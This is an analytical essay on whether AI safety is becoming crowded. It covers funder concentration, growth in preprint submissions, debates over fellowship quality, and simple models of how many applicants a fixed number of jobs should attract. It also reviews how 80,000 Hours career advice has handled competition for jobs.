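Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the fund won't pay for lobbying or political giving. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that Coefficient's position also prevents it from funding whole groups of projects. Campaigners can therefore struggle to raise money in a year when researchers have plenty, and a new researcher doesn't necessarily take money from campaigners.

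Relying on one funder makes everyone's position less secure. If Coefficient supplied 60% of the field's philanthropic money and cut its giving by a third, the field would lose 20% of that money, and the other funders would have to give 50% more to replace it. If Coefficient misjudges a line of research, the people working on it also have few other places to apply. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's main backers, went to prison for cryptocurrency fraud, and the head of an animal welfare charity told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

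Coefficient's chief executive said in July 2026 that the organisation might grow a lot but he didn't expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". New donors would reduce the risk that one foundation's change of mind harms the whole field. They would do less to protect the field from a fall in AI share prices, since much of the new wealth consists of shares in AI companies. Researchers whose work criticises those companies may also prefer donors who made their money elsewhere.

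### Time, credit and attention

Newcomers take up established researchers' time even when nobody loses a grant. A researcher who supervises a newcomer has fewer hours for their own work, and gets them back only if the newcomer becomes a productive colleague. Newcomers' papers also need reviewers. Suppose 100 experienced researchers write 100 papers a year and each paper needs three reviews, so each researcher writes three reviews a year. If 50 newcomers write another 50 papers but aren't yet ready to review, each experienced researcher would have to write 4.5 reviews a year.

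The number of papers has grown quickly on arXiv, the largest server for research papers that haven't yet gone through peer review. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) gives the totals for three Septembers:

| Month | Papers submitted |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

Submissions to the preprint server first doubled in eight years, then doubled again in two. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about 22 per hundred papers. On 1 October the server therefore limited each person to two new submissions a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. The total still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This isn't surprising, because the limit affects only people who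 would otherwise have submitted more than two papers in a month.

Most of this growth has little to do with newcomers to AI safety. Boboris describes a sharp rise in submissions per author and names AI tools as one cause. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the limit, reports that submissions in the server's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. A field whose staff grows by 25% a year grows by only 56% in that time. If someone reads the same number of AI papers each month as two years ago, the share of new papers they read has fallen to less than a sixth of what it was.

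Avasthi objects that volunteers' time, rather than the amount of good science, now determines how much research the server publishes. The same could happen in AI safety if AI lets each researcher write several times as many papers. A newcomer who checks other people's results or summarises them well would then save established researchers time, whereas another minor paper would take up more of it.

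Competition for credit is harder to measure. Michael Nielsen, quoted on Issa Rice's wiki, says that people in an overcrowded field can feel more competition and become less willing to share, even when there are more resources per person. Groups pursuing the same result have a reason to publish early, as groups working on protein structures did. This may happen in the busier parts of AI safety, but probably not in areas with only a few researchers.

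Growth can also push people towards fashionable topics. Coefficient's 2025 call for technical proposals listed the directions it most wanted to fund, and a researcher with a different idea may find it harder to attract money and junior colleagues. Kidd (2023) argues in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* that the field should pursue approaches that fail for different reasons. If two approaches each have a 20% chance of success and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is 36%. Newcomers add this benefit only if they spread across different approaches. Doubling the number of people on one approach would do as well only if it raised that approach's chance of success from 20% to 36%.

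### What established researchers gain

New colleagues can create opportunities as well as compete for them. By 2023, three MATS alumni had started organisations or teams, including Apollo, that hired other researchers. Newcomers also build tools that others use, and a specialist in security or statistics can make a whole team's work more reliable. Researchers whose projects have stalled for lack of one skill benefit most.

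AI safety has also become more respected in academia. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that, until quite recently, most academics considered work on making advanced AI behave as intended "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in universities and says that academia has no shortage of students. This interest makes it easier for established researchers to find doctoral students and persuade a department that their subject is serious. Growth in the number of safety researchers probably helped the field gain respect, but rapid progress in AI would have changed many academics' minds anyway.

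A larger field can also have more political influence. Legislators have more independent experts to consult, and organisations can share the work of responding to consultations. Everyone in the field shares these benefits, but the harms fall mainly on people who supervise, review or compete in the same area. An experienced researcher may therefore be right that crowding has made their own position worse, even if the field's growth does more good than harm overall.

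### Has the quality of newcomers fallen?

The sharpest dispute about quality concerns MATS. In the online discussion of Kidd's 2025 argument for more founders, a critic claimed that the typical participant had got worse over several rounds, and that half of participants couldn't explain at the end of the programme why AI might threaten humanity's existence. The critic said newer participants might be better at machine learning, but thought they contributed less to the field than earlier ones. Kidd replied that mentors' ratings, job placements and CodeSignal coding test scores had consistently risen.

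Both could be right, because technical skill is different from understanding why the work matters. Another commenter suggested that the two might have diverged as the programme grew. The first rounds drew on people who had thought about AI risk for years, but most of those people have already applied, so the programme had to admit more newcomers to the subject. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth rounds guessed that quality had fallen slightly. They met fewer people who impressed them in the later round, but also fewer very weak ones. Most participants in that round were very concerned about existential risk, though some had no particular concern about it.

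The measurements don't support either side strongly. Average mentor ratings in the May 2026 selection analysis neither rose nor fell steadily, and coding scores were almost unrelated to those ratings, so higher coding scores are weak evidence of better researchers. Job placements depend on how many employers are hiring. The critic's claim rests on personal impressions, and people may remember the best members of an early group more clearly than the average ones.

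MATS could test the claim easily. It already asks applicants about their motivation, so it could take answers from admitted applicants in different years, remove the names and dates, and have experienced researchers rate how well each person understood the risks. A short written test at the end of the programme would show how much fellows learn there. The result matters most for people who will choose their own research questions, because they need more of this understanding than an engineer who builds testing software to somebody else's design.

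### A changing culture

Issa Rice's wiki describes AI safety before about 2013 as almost entirely a volunteer effort with many features of a *scenius*, a creative scene whose members bring out the best in each other. By 2021, according to the wiki, it had become professional and prestigious. The worry is that such a field attracts people who mainly want a good career, and that its members then help each other less. The wiki discusses several responses, including moving to another small field, staying because the problem matters more than the atmosphere, or starting a small group within AI safety.

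A field's growth rate may matter more than its size. If nobody leaves and a field grows by 10% a year, 17% of its members have been there for less than two years. At 25% a year the figure is 36%, and at 100% it is 75%, or three newcomers for every experienced member who could teach them how the field works. By McAleese's counts, AI safety as a whole is growing at well below 100% a year, but some organisations have doubled in a year. Newcomers are most likely to learn mostly from each other in those organisations.

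However, a change of culture can be an improvement. A small group whose members know each other well may share mistakes that people from other fields may notice. Members who miss the old atmosphere aren't the best judges of whether it produced better research.

In 2023, when MATS was much smaller, *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023) responded to three similar worries: that training programmes produced more researchers than there were jobs, that they drew people into making AI more powerful, and that naive or too deferential newcomers lowered the standard of thinking.

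On jobs, Kidd expected more organisations and funders to appear and pointed to alumni who were already hiring. Alumni who went back to a university or company could still count as successes if they did more safety work there or gained skills for a later job. Kidd was right about growth, as the field has more than doubled since 2022 by McAleese's counts. But Kidd was defending one programme when there were far fewer places, and the forecast doesn't show that the field can employ everyone from twenty research fellowships.

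On the second complaint, Kidd argued that most participants would have worked in AI anyway. The typical participant was a graduate student in computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS advertised mainly through AI safety and effective altruism channels, to reach people who already cared about the risks. Kidd thought one more safety researcher did enough good to outweigh five to ten more people working on AI's capabilities.

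That ratio is a judgement, but the argument would still hold if it were lower. In Clay's data on nine fellowships, alumni working in AI safety outnumbered those at leading AI companies outside the safety teams by about 18 to one. Each of those company employees would have to do about 18 times as much harm as a safety researcher does good to cancel out the benefit. The comparison is less reassuring to critics who think some work by safety teams also speeds up AI. It also ignores what alumni would have done without a fellowship. One former recruiter recalled that the person whose mind they had most clearly changed about AI safety went on to take a job in capabilities research at OpenAI.

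MATS responded to the third complaint with training. Kidd's post describes a curriculum that combined a broad survey of the literature with deeper work on one subject and practice in judging evidence. Support staff helped participants plan their research and deal with problems they might hide from a mentor who would later assess them. This is a sensible way to pass on a field's knowledge when mentors are busy, but later complaints about MATS suggest that some participants still finish without a clear idea of why the work matters.

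## Competing for a fixed number of jobs

If the field has twenty junior posts this year and fills them all, anyone who gets one keeps somebody else out. The successful applicant adds the gap between their work and what the next-best candidate would have done in the post, plus the difference the displaced candidate makes elsewhere.

### A chain of three people and three jobs

Suppose Ana is deciding whether to apply for a research job. If she stays away, Ben gets it and Chloe gets a job testing AI models. If she applies, Ben and Chloe each move down one place. The numbers show how much good each person would do in a year.

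| Job | If Ana applies | If Ana stays away | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Ana, 100 | Ben, 90 | 10 |
| Testing AI models | Ben, 70 | Chloe, 60 | 10 |
| Running a fellowship | Chloe, 40 | nobody, 0 | 40 |

Ana adds 60, although she is only 10 better than Ben at research. Most of her contribution comes from the fellowship, which now has somebody to run it. Her full counterfactual impact is this figure minus whatever good she would have done in another career.

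*Replaceability with differing priorities* calls this a displacement chain and adds up the differences in the same way. The chain can end early. If Ben goes back to an ordinary software job after losing to Ana, Chloe stays in testing, nobody runs the fellowship, and Ana adds only 10.

Ben might instead work on animal welfare. Ana's decision then helps animals, which matters to her only as far as she cares about that cause. The post argues that people further along a chain are less likely to share the first person's priorities. If only 10% of a community shares them, work at the far end of a long chain may be worth about a tenth as much to that person as it seems. Someone with unusual priorities therefore has more reason to look for a job that would otherwise stay unfilled.

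In its early years, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that the direct impact of a job is typically close to zero, because somebody else would have done it. It apologised in 2015 because it worried that it had put people off useful work. If a person's impact is large, it is still large even if replaceability halves it.

### An engineer's gamble

A model published in October 2025 applies this reasoning to people who change careers to work on AI safety. Its main example is Alice, a fictional senior software engineer in her thirties who gives $18,000 a year to charity. She has saved enough to spend six months out of work looking for a safety job.

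The model first treats her search as a private gamble. It uses six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that one application succeeds
- *r*, the number of suitable openings a year
- *G*, what she gains each year if she gets a job, counting both her own income and the good she does
- *c*, the yearly cost of being out of work
- *d*, the yearly rate at which she discounts future gains
- *L*, the longest she will search, in years

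The expected value of the search is

(r × p × G ÷ d − c) × (1 − e^(−(r × p + d) × L)) ÷ (r × p + d)

The first bracket is the expected gain from a year of searching minus its cost. The rest of the formula is the discounted time she can expect to spend searching, which is always positive. The search is therefore worthwhile if the first bracket is positive, that is, if *p* is greater than c × d ÷ (r × G).

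The length of the search doesn't affect this threshold. If the first month of searching is worthwhile, so is the sixth, provided that Alice learns nothing from her rejections.

Being out of work costs her $50,000 a year (c). With a discount rate of one third (d) and 24 openings a year (r), c × d ÷ r is about $690, the figure in the model. A safety job would cost her $78,000 a year in lost pay and donations. If her work did $100,000 worth of good a year, and she valued that as highly as her own money, she would gain $22,000 a year. She would then break even if each application had a 3.2% chance of success.

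Twelve applications at 3.2% each give Alice a 32% chance of at least one offer, so it can be reasonable for her to attempt a career change that will fail two times out of three. But the threshold is sensitive to her guess about the value of the work. If the job did $90,000 worth of good instead of $100,000, she would need a 5.8% chance per application.

### The best number of applicants for the field

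The model's second step leaves out Alice's salary because a pay cut doesn't reduce the good she does. When she fails, the field mainly loses the donations she would have made. If the number of jobs is fixed, each additional applicant means one more person who fails to get one, but also a chance of a better hire.

Suppose there are *k* jobs and *N* other applicants, and employers hire the best *k* people. Suppose that quality, meaning the good a person would do in the job each year, follows an exponential distribution with mean μ. Then people above any given level exceed it by μ on average.

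A newcomer gets a job only by beating the person who would otherwise have come *k*th. On average, the successful newcomer beats that person by μ, whether there are 100 competitors or 1,000. Everyone has the same chance of success before employers assess them, k ÷ (N + 1), so one more applicant adds

μ × k ÷ (N + 1)

With 20 jobs and a mean of $100,000, one more applicant adds about $19,800 when there are 100 others, and $2,000 when there are 1,000. A successful applicant adds $100,000 in both cases, but the chance of success falls from about 20% to 2%.

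If a failed attempt costs the field $18,000 and we count one year of a new employee's work, the best applicant pool has about 110 people. Beyond that, we should expect another applicant to cost the field more than they add.

That answer depends heavily on how long the costs and benefits last. Alice gives $18,000 a year, so a six-month search costs charities only $9,000, while the person hired may stay for years. If a hire's work is worth three times its first-year value, one more applicant is worthwhile as long as they add at least $3,000 a year. The best pool then has about 670 people, six times as many.

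### When a few people do most of the good

The exponential distribution has a light tail, so extremely good candidates are very rare. The next table compares it with three heavier-tailed distributions, with the same 20 jobs and mean of $100,000. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve. In a power law with an exponent of 2, doubling the required quality cuts the number of people who meet it to a quarter. With an exponent of 1.5, it cuts the number to about a third.

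| Distribution of quality | Share of the total from the best 1% | One more applicant adds, pool of 100 | One more applicant adds, pool of 1,000 | Best pool if they must add $18,000 | Best pool if they must add $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6% | $20,000 | $2,000 | 110 | 670 |
| Log-normal (standard deviation of the logarithm 1) | 9% | $28,000 | $5,000 | 190 | 2,000 |
| Power law, exponent 2 | 10% | $22,000 | $7,000 | 150 | 5,500 |
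| Power law, exponent 1.5 | 22% | $39,000 | $18,000 | 1,000 | 216,000 |

With heavy tails, a successful applicant adds more on average when the pool is larger. Under the power law with an exponent of 1.5, the average is about $194,000 in a pool of 100 and $900,000 in a pool of 1,000. This is because beating 980 people in the larger pool is evidence of being one of the rare candidates who are far better than the rest. The chance of success still falls as the pool grows, so the value of applying falls too, but much more slowly than with a light tail.

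In the model's third step, Alice counts only what she would add beyond the person she displaces. The stated result is that with a light tail she would always lose by changing careers. This is true only if successful applicants add less on average than the $78,000 she gives up. If they added an average of $100,000, she would gain if her chances of success were high enough.

In the model's illustrative heavy-tailed case, the best pool has around 11,600 people, but people keep entering until it has more than 178,000. This happens in the model because Alice keeps applying as long as an application adds at least $690, whereas it would be best for the field if people stopped once that amount fell to $18,000.

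The two pool sizes are consistent with a smaller difference between thresholds than $18,000 versus $690. The $18,000 figure is based on a very long search. For a six-month search, the model's formula gives about $2,800, which is about four times $690. Under a power law with an exponent of 2, cutting the threshold to a quarter makes the pool 16 times as large, close to the published 15-fold difference.

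The $690 threshold is doubtful because the model treats a person's chance of getting any of the jobs as roughly the chance that each application succeeds. With 24 jobs and 1,000 applicants, that chance is 2.4%. If all 1,000 people applied for all 24 jobs, this assumption would imply 576 offers for 24 positions.

Dividing the chance by 24 corrects this error and raises Alice's threshold to about $16,700, which is close to $18,000 and far above $2,800. The large excess of applicants therefore disappears. If anything, people like Alice would stop too soon for the good of the field, because they take into account their own lost income, which isn't a loss to the field.

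Too many people could still apply if they ignored the applicants they would displace. In a pool of 1,000 with exponentially distributed quality, the average person hired does $489,000 worth of good a year but adds only $100,000 to what the field would have achieved anyway. An applicant who counted the full $489,000 would overestimate their contribution almost fivefold.

### Three assumptions that matter

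In the model, the number of jobs doesn't depend on who applies. This is often roughly true over a few months, but the field adds posts every year. Some employers create a post when they meet somebody exceptional, and founders create their own. Suppose one successful applicant in four gets an additional post instead of displacing anyone. In the exponential case with 1,000 applicants, one more applicant then adds about $3,900 instead of $2,000, before counting the extra salaries. At a threshold of $18,000, the best pool grows from 110 applicants to about 170.

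This weakens the case against a large pool only if employers expand because they find good applicants. If a shortage of money or supervisors limits hiring, the number of jobs may grow every year, but one more good applicant may not increase it.

The second assumption is that employers can see exactly how good each applicant is. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $30,000. On average, the best of 1,000 applicants is $22,000 better than the best of 100. But if employers' assessments have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the larger pool improves the hire by only $11,000. In the contest for 20 jobs, if employers in effect filled half of the jobs at random, the best pool size would also fall by about half, from 110 to 55. Errors of this size are plausible, since MATS's application data had correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 with fellows' later ratings.

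The third assumption is that the outcomes of Alice's applications are independent. In practice, someone who doesn't suit one safety job is less likely to suit the next. Suppose one person in ten with her background has a 32% chance at each job and the other nine have no chance at any. The average chance per job is still 3.2%, but the chance of at least one offer from twelve applications falls from 32% to 10%.

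Each rejection then makes it less likely that Alice is one of the suitable people. After six, the chance has fallen from 10% to about 1%, so she can stop after three months and save half the cost of the search.

Employers' applicant pools also overlap. In a recruitment model described by UCLA Anderson Review, unsuitable applicants who are rejected apply to the next employer. For example, if 20 of 100 applicants are suitable and the first employer hires ten people, nine of them suitable, the next employer sees 90 applicants, of whom only 11 (12%) are suitable. This could help explain how a safety organisation can receive hundreds of applications and still struggle to fill a post.

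Employers also do not always pursue the best people first. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) analyses firms that compete for the same applicants and finds that, to avoid competition, a firm may do best to interview the top and third tenths of candidates but skip the second. A strong applicant might then get fewer interviews than a slightly weaker one.

### How far behind is the second-best candidate?

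According to 80,000 Hours, the best candidate for an AI safety job is often significantly better than the second-best. If so, when the best candidate turns down an offer, the employer may have to hire someone much weaker or leave the post empty.

In a discussion titled *If you lose your top choice due to insufficient salary*, the main recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism, with more than six years' experience of its hiring, couldn't remember a case in which the top two candidates were indistinguishable. They guessed that the best candidate might often have twice the impact of the second. Sometimes the gap was so large that the organisation hired nobody after losing its first choice, and important work didn't happen.

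Someone who mostly hired operations staff at another organisation reported the opposite. For non-senior posts, they usually chose fairly arbitrarily between several good candidates. They suggested that the Centre might select more heavily for shared values, which would leave it with fewer acceptable candidates.

Part of the disagreement may come from the number of people each employer hires at once. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019) simulated applicant pools of different sizes. When ability followed a bell curve, the gap between the best two candidates shrank as the pool grew and levelled out at about 0.3 standard deviations. When ability followed a log-normal distribution, the gap grew, so the best candidate became harder to replace as more people applied. But the gap stayed the same in a less unequal log-normal distribution, where the logarithm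 of ability had a standard deviation of 0.4.

Even in the simulation with the growing gap, the difference between the tenth and eleventh candidates was only a twentieth of the difference between the first and second. An organisation hiring ten people therefore has a hard time choosing the tenth, even if it would hate to lose the first.

In the contest for 20 jobs, with 1,000 applicants and a power law with an exponent of 1.5, the best person hired does about $8.5 million more good a year than the 21st candidate, who just misses out, while the 20th does only about $15,500 more. The average gap, $900,000, is far from both figures. Someone who learns they were the last to get an offer should expect to be highly replaceable, even in a field with very unequal talent. The recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism encouraged people with offers to ask how close the next candidate was.

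In a survey, leaders of effective altruism organisations estimated how much more their first choice for a job was worth to them than their second. The median estimate was $50,000 for junior posts and $225,000 for senior ones, but only seven people answered, according to a critic. Another reader calculated that these estimates made the gap about a third of a job's total value. An employer would then be equally happy with its first choice working two thirds of full time or its second choice working full time. That may be true of some senior posts, but it is hard to believe of most junior ones.

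*Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on …* points out a further problem with surveys that ask what existing staff are worth. The answers describe people who have already been selected and trained. Future employees still need both, which takes senior staff's time, and some won't work out. If a successful hire is worth $500,000, half of hires succeed, and each hire costs $100,000 in staff time whether or not it succeeds, a new hire is worth $150,000 on average.

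Many runners-up also seem to be good. *More sharing of top candidates*, a 2025 memo, urges organisations to pass on the names of candidates who impressed them in the late stages but didn't get an offer. A commenter on *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* suspected that employers with 300 to 500 applicants per job turn away many people about as capable as those they hire. Neither source measured how those people performed afterwards.

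Employers rarely find out how much better their first choice is than their second, because they don't deliberately hire the second. But some organisations do hire the second choice when the first declines, and they could compare how these people perform with how first choices perform in similar posts. If the two groups did equally well, employers would have been overestimating the gap.

### How unequal is research talent?

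The case for a very large pool depends on productivity having a heavy tail, and how heavy the tail is varies by occupation. In the figures that 80,000 Hours reviewed in 2021, productivity in many ordinary jobs has a lighter tail than the exponential distribution, while start-up founders' equity is far more unequal than any row of the table.

Research probably lies between these extremes, but it is hard to say where. 80,000 Hours notes evidence that output follows a bell curve even in some complex jobs, such as being a doctor. It suspects that output is more unequal in academic research, but warns that measures such as citation counts are likely to overstate the differences. Citations depend on luck and fame as well as on the value of the work.

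Employers can select for ability but not for luck, so the best people they can hire may be much less exceptional than the most productive researchers. Suppose researchers' output follows the log-normal distribution in the table, so the most productive 1% produce 9% of the total. If luck accounts for half of the variance in the logarithm of output, an employer who judged ability perfectly could expect the most able 1% to produce only about 5% of the total. That is slightly less than in the exponential case, in which a large pool quickly loses its value.

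Applicants for a job may also vary less in ability than the whole population does. As 80,000 Hours points out, people who would be very bad at the job seldom apply, and overqualified people look for something more senior. But some of the best candidates apply only after strong encouragement, and inviting them may help more than another public appeal that attracts hundreds of average applicants.

On this evidence, the value of work in junior safety posts seems unlikely to have a tail as heavy as a power law with an exponent of 1.5. A tail that heavy is more plausible for people who found organisations or open up new lines of research, though nobody seems to have measured it in AI safety. A funder could ask experienced researchers to rate the work of a whole group of former fellows without seeing their names, once after two years and again after five. Ability would be the likely reason if the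 same few people produced most of the valuable work in both periods, while luck would explain more if the top people changed.

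## How career advice handles crowding

People deciding whether to apply for a job or fellowship rarely know how strong the other candidates are, so many rely on career advice. The best-known adviser in this field, 80,000 Hours, has changed its message about crowding several times since it was founded in 2012.

### From replaceability to "talent gaps"

Around 2012, the effective altruism movement had many keen members but little money. In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, the 80,000 Hours co-founder recalls that the organisation's salaries were about £15,000 a year. At the time, replaceability was an argument for *earning to give*, or taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. Somebody else would probably fill a charity job, but few people in a well-paid job would donate 30% of their income. In July 2015, 80,000 Hours apologised for its early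 statements about replaceability, but in the same post it still defended this use of the argument.

Four months later, 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) urged the movement to do less earning to give and more direct work. It counted a cause as short of a type of talent if one more paid worker of that type would achieve much more than a donation equal to their salary. AI safety was one of its examples. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had added $1 million to fund the remaining good proposals. Other donors wanted to pay for safety researchers but thought there were too few good ones.

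The post warned that only a fraction of people can fill any particular gap, but many readers took away a simpler message. Richard Ngo wrote in *The career and the community* (2019) that the phrase "talent-constrained" had been very misleading, and that talented people, particularly recent graduates without job skills, had failed to find work in the movement and become disillusioned.

80,000 Hours had tried to correct the misunderstanding in November 2018 with *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, which explains that fields lack specific skills, not talent in general, and that a gap may exist because most people can't fill it. A typical hiring process accepts 1% to 10% of applicants, so an employer three times as keen to hire as usual would still reject at least 70% of them.

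### What rejected applicants reported

In February 2019 a former medical student published *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. They had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. They applied for twenty positions in grantmaking, movement building and work on the long-term future, withdrew from three, and received no offers. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, including 50 hours for one research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute.

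A commenter spent 30 hours applying to the same programme and got in. The first applicant mainly wished they had known how competitive the jobs were. They would have chosen more carefully where to apply and explored other careers sooner. Two personal accounts can't show what a typical applicant should expect.

Arden Koehler, who was about to join 80,000 Hours, discussed its part in job-seekers' frustrations in *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours' research that might help with job-search frustrations*. The organisation knew most about employers within effective altruism, so it featured their jobs more often, even though most people's best options were elsewhere. It had also repeated that effective altruism wasn't all about earning to give, which corrected some people's mistake but led others to think donating was a bad option for almost everyone. Koehler thought many readers treated its recommendations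 as a single ranking of careers and felt worse about themselves when employers at the top rejected them. The alternative was for each reader to rank only the careers open to them.

*Don't be bycatch*, from March 2021, uses the fishing term for animals caught by accident to describe people who join a movement looking for major donors and highly effective workers, then fail to become either. It advises them to aim for twenty years of steady growth, start with small projects and ask people what they need.

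One commenter went through this advice point by point and found most of it unconvincing. Slow preparation may come too late if advanced AI arrives soon, and small projects that lead nowhere were part of the original complaint. Another commenter thought the movement should change how it treats newcomers, for example by giving them mentors who know which jobs are worth applying for. That seems a better response to a shortage of information than asking each applicant to be more patient.

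### The advice in 2026

80,000 Hours now names the roles it considers hard to fill, but it still encourages many people to apply. In *AI safety technical research*, it tells strong software engineers that they could apply for some research jobs right now, even without machine learning experience. It also recommends the harder-to-fill fieldbuilding jobs to people who would make good researchers.

Todd's book *80,000 Hours* came out in May 2026 (Penguin, *80,000 Hours*, 2026). Publishers Weekly's *80,000 Hours* summarises the book's central advice as getting good at something that helps others instead of following a passion. Before publication, the organisation 80,000 Hours said it hoped the book would reach many more people, since surveys suggest that over 95% of college graduates have never heard of the organisation.

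In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Todd recommended that people who want to work on AI risk take a short course, build a sample project, apply broadly, and ask employers how to become the best candidate within three months. Todd said people could move into operations, communications or policy in a couple of months without a background in AI. For those who stay in their current careers, Todd suggested donating, spreading accurate ideas about AI and building political support for a possible pause in its development.

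A couple of months is probably optimistic for many of them, since a single hiring process can take eight months. An 80,000 Hours adviser who has spoken with hundreds of people reports that almost everyone they advised who found safety work followed the same basic steps. This doesn't show how often the steps work, because people who didn't find safety work may have followed them too.

### Who pays for failed attempts?

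The argument for encouraging many people to apply is that few are suitable and it is hard to tell in advance which ones. 80,000 Hours often sees people rule themselves out of jobs they would have been suited to.

Suppose an appeal attracts 100 extra applicants who spend 15 hours each, or about 38 working weeks in total, and one of them gets a job. If the new employee achieves twice as much as the candidate they displaced, their extra output makes up for the applicants' time within a year, but if they achieve only 10% more, this takes more than seven years.

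The October 2025 analysis of career changes discussed earlier points out that advisers don't lose those 38 weeks themselves. It adds that organisations may come to pursue large numbers of applications because these are easier to see than good matches. It also argues that nobody can tell whether the advice does more good than harm without data on success rates and on how much candidates differ.

80,000 Hours reports thousands of career changes, but calculating a success rate also requires knowing how many people tried. It also reasons that if BlueDot's courses made each of nearly 1,000 people about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would deserve credit for the equivalent of almost 100 careers. This estimate subtracts nothing for the other 6,000 people the courses reached, some of whom may have spent months on unsuccessful applications.

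In reply to parts of this criticism, 80,000 Hours says that fieldbuilding usually just prompts people to think more carefully about their careers, and that people tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them. It also thinks people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, though it admits that those who never get involved are hard to survey. But this reply doesn't address the main complaint, because the 2019 applicant had a good first impression and became discouraged after a year of rejections.

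A reader raised the complaint again in February 2026, in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*. They argued that a call for more people sounds very different from an admission that "a handful of elite roles exist" and most people will support the work indirectly. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that applicants often have great credentials but lack the particular skills or knowledge of the field that a role requires. Barnes added that organisations may need more people without having enough managers to take them on. This concedes a good deal, because more applicants would ease the shortage of managers only if some of them could manage others.

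Advice that discourages people has downsides too, as 80,000 Hours acknowledged in its 2015 apology. Its staff have also written that they hate the idea of demotivating readers but don't know how to highlight very competitive jobs without doing so. Publishing success rates for people with different backgrounds would help with both problems.

### A calculator for one application

Pivotal has tried to help people make this decision with numbers. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* presents a calculator for its own programme. Its inputs combine as follows:

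expected value = chance of success × (money + other benefits − value of the alternative) + value of the information − cost of applying

One of Pivotal's examples is an early-career professional with a 10% chance of getting into the fellowship. It would give them £7,500 in stipend, travel and meals, plus other benefits they value at £10,000, such as contacts and the good they could do. Their current job would pay £16,000 over the same period. In the calculator, the information they gain from applying is worth £10. The application takes three hours, which they value at £60 each.

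A place would leave them £1,500 better off. The expected value of applying is 10% of that, plus £10, minus £180, or −£20, so they shouldn't apply. If they finished the application in two hours, the result would be +£40. Raising the estimate of the other benefits from £10,000 to £10,200 instead would bring the result to zero. Nobody can estimate contacts and good works that precisely, so the calculator is better for finding out which guesses matter than for making a close decision.

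It also leaves out the applicant who would otherwise have got the place. Pivotal notes that applying raises your own chance a lot and lowers everyone else's slightly. But if the number of places is fixed, those slight reductions add up to your gain. Suppose half of the £10,000 is good done for others, and the displaced applicant would have done 80% as much. The benefit then falls by £4,000 and accepting a place leaves a loss of £2,500, so applying isn't worthwhile even for someone certain to get in.

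Another omission is the other applications a person could have made. A discouraged applicant pointed out in the comments that many people apply for as much as they have energy for, so one more application here means one fewer somewhere else. Applicants may also learn more from applying to a programme with better odds, because an interview is more informative than a standard rejection. Pivotal's staff replied that applicants can include this in the value of their time, and that what they would do during the fellowship matters more because the fellowship lasts over a hundred times as long as the application. But for someone with a 2% chance of getting in, a fellowship a hundred times as long as the application amounts to only twice as many expected hours.

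The commenter's last objection was that repeated rejections are demoralising. Pivotal suggested that people who hate applying could value their time at £200 an hour. That rate accounts for how unpleasant applying is, but not for the loss if someone gives up and never applies for a job they would have got.

### Alternatives to joining the queue

For people with a job they can keep, the safest option is to test their fit before leaving it. 80,000 Hours has recommended small tests since at least 2018, such as talking to people in the field or making one application, and says most people probably shouldn't quit their jobs to try. Testing fit alongside a job is slow. Six hours a week for six months adds up to about four weeks of full-time work, a third of a MATS fellowship, and parents or people with demanding jobs may not have six hours a week to spare.

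Someone who needs money for a career break can apply for a grant and treat a refusal as evidence about their suitability. Suppose one applicant in five is suitable, and a funder supports 60% of suitable applicants and 10% of the others. A refusal then lowers the chance that an applicant is suitable from 20% to 10%. If the funder rejects half its applications unread and applies those rates to the rest, a refusal lowers the chance only to about 16%. Grantmakers' time is scarce, so before giving up, applicants should ask whether anyone assessed their proposal.

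Donating suits people who earn well and have no rare skill that the field needs. Koehler wrote that 80,000 Hours considers earning to give the best option for a substantial number of people. But more money helps only if someone can use it. Todd gave METR as an example of a good place to donate. It has about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter. At that rate, finishing them all would take roughly four to eight years, and donations would shorten that only if METR could find people to hire. A donor may also care about several causes. Someone who gives to animal charities and moves into AI safety has to weigh a loss for animals against a gain in safety, which is hard without a common unit.

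Moving to a scarcer role works best for people who already have experience in management, operations or security. Beginners may struggle to get these roles too. Commenters on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* reported that organisations hesitate to take on inexperienced operations staff. One suggested this is because poor operations work can damage the whole organisation, while poor research mostly wastes a mentor's time. Fieldbuilding experience counts for less outside AI safety, and 80,000 Hours thinks it is easier to move from research or policy into fieldbuilding than the other way round.

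Other people start working without waiting for anyone to choose them. One newcomer who had spent seven months on applications argued in a widely discussed post that people should find a project they believe in and offer specific help. A volunteer mentioned in the post helped with a set of AI safety websites so competently that the founder handed over the organisation. This route suits people with savings and enough knowledge to see what needs doing. Several readers objected that many people have children, debts or no family support, and said they had seen some people feel pressure to quit their jobs or degrees. In policy, a beginner without contacts or experience can also do harm, so fixing errors on a website is a much safer first project than lobbying a minister.

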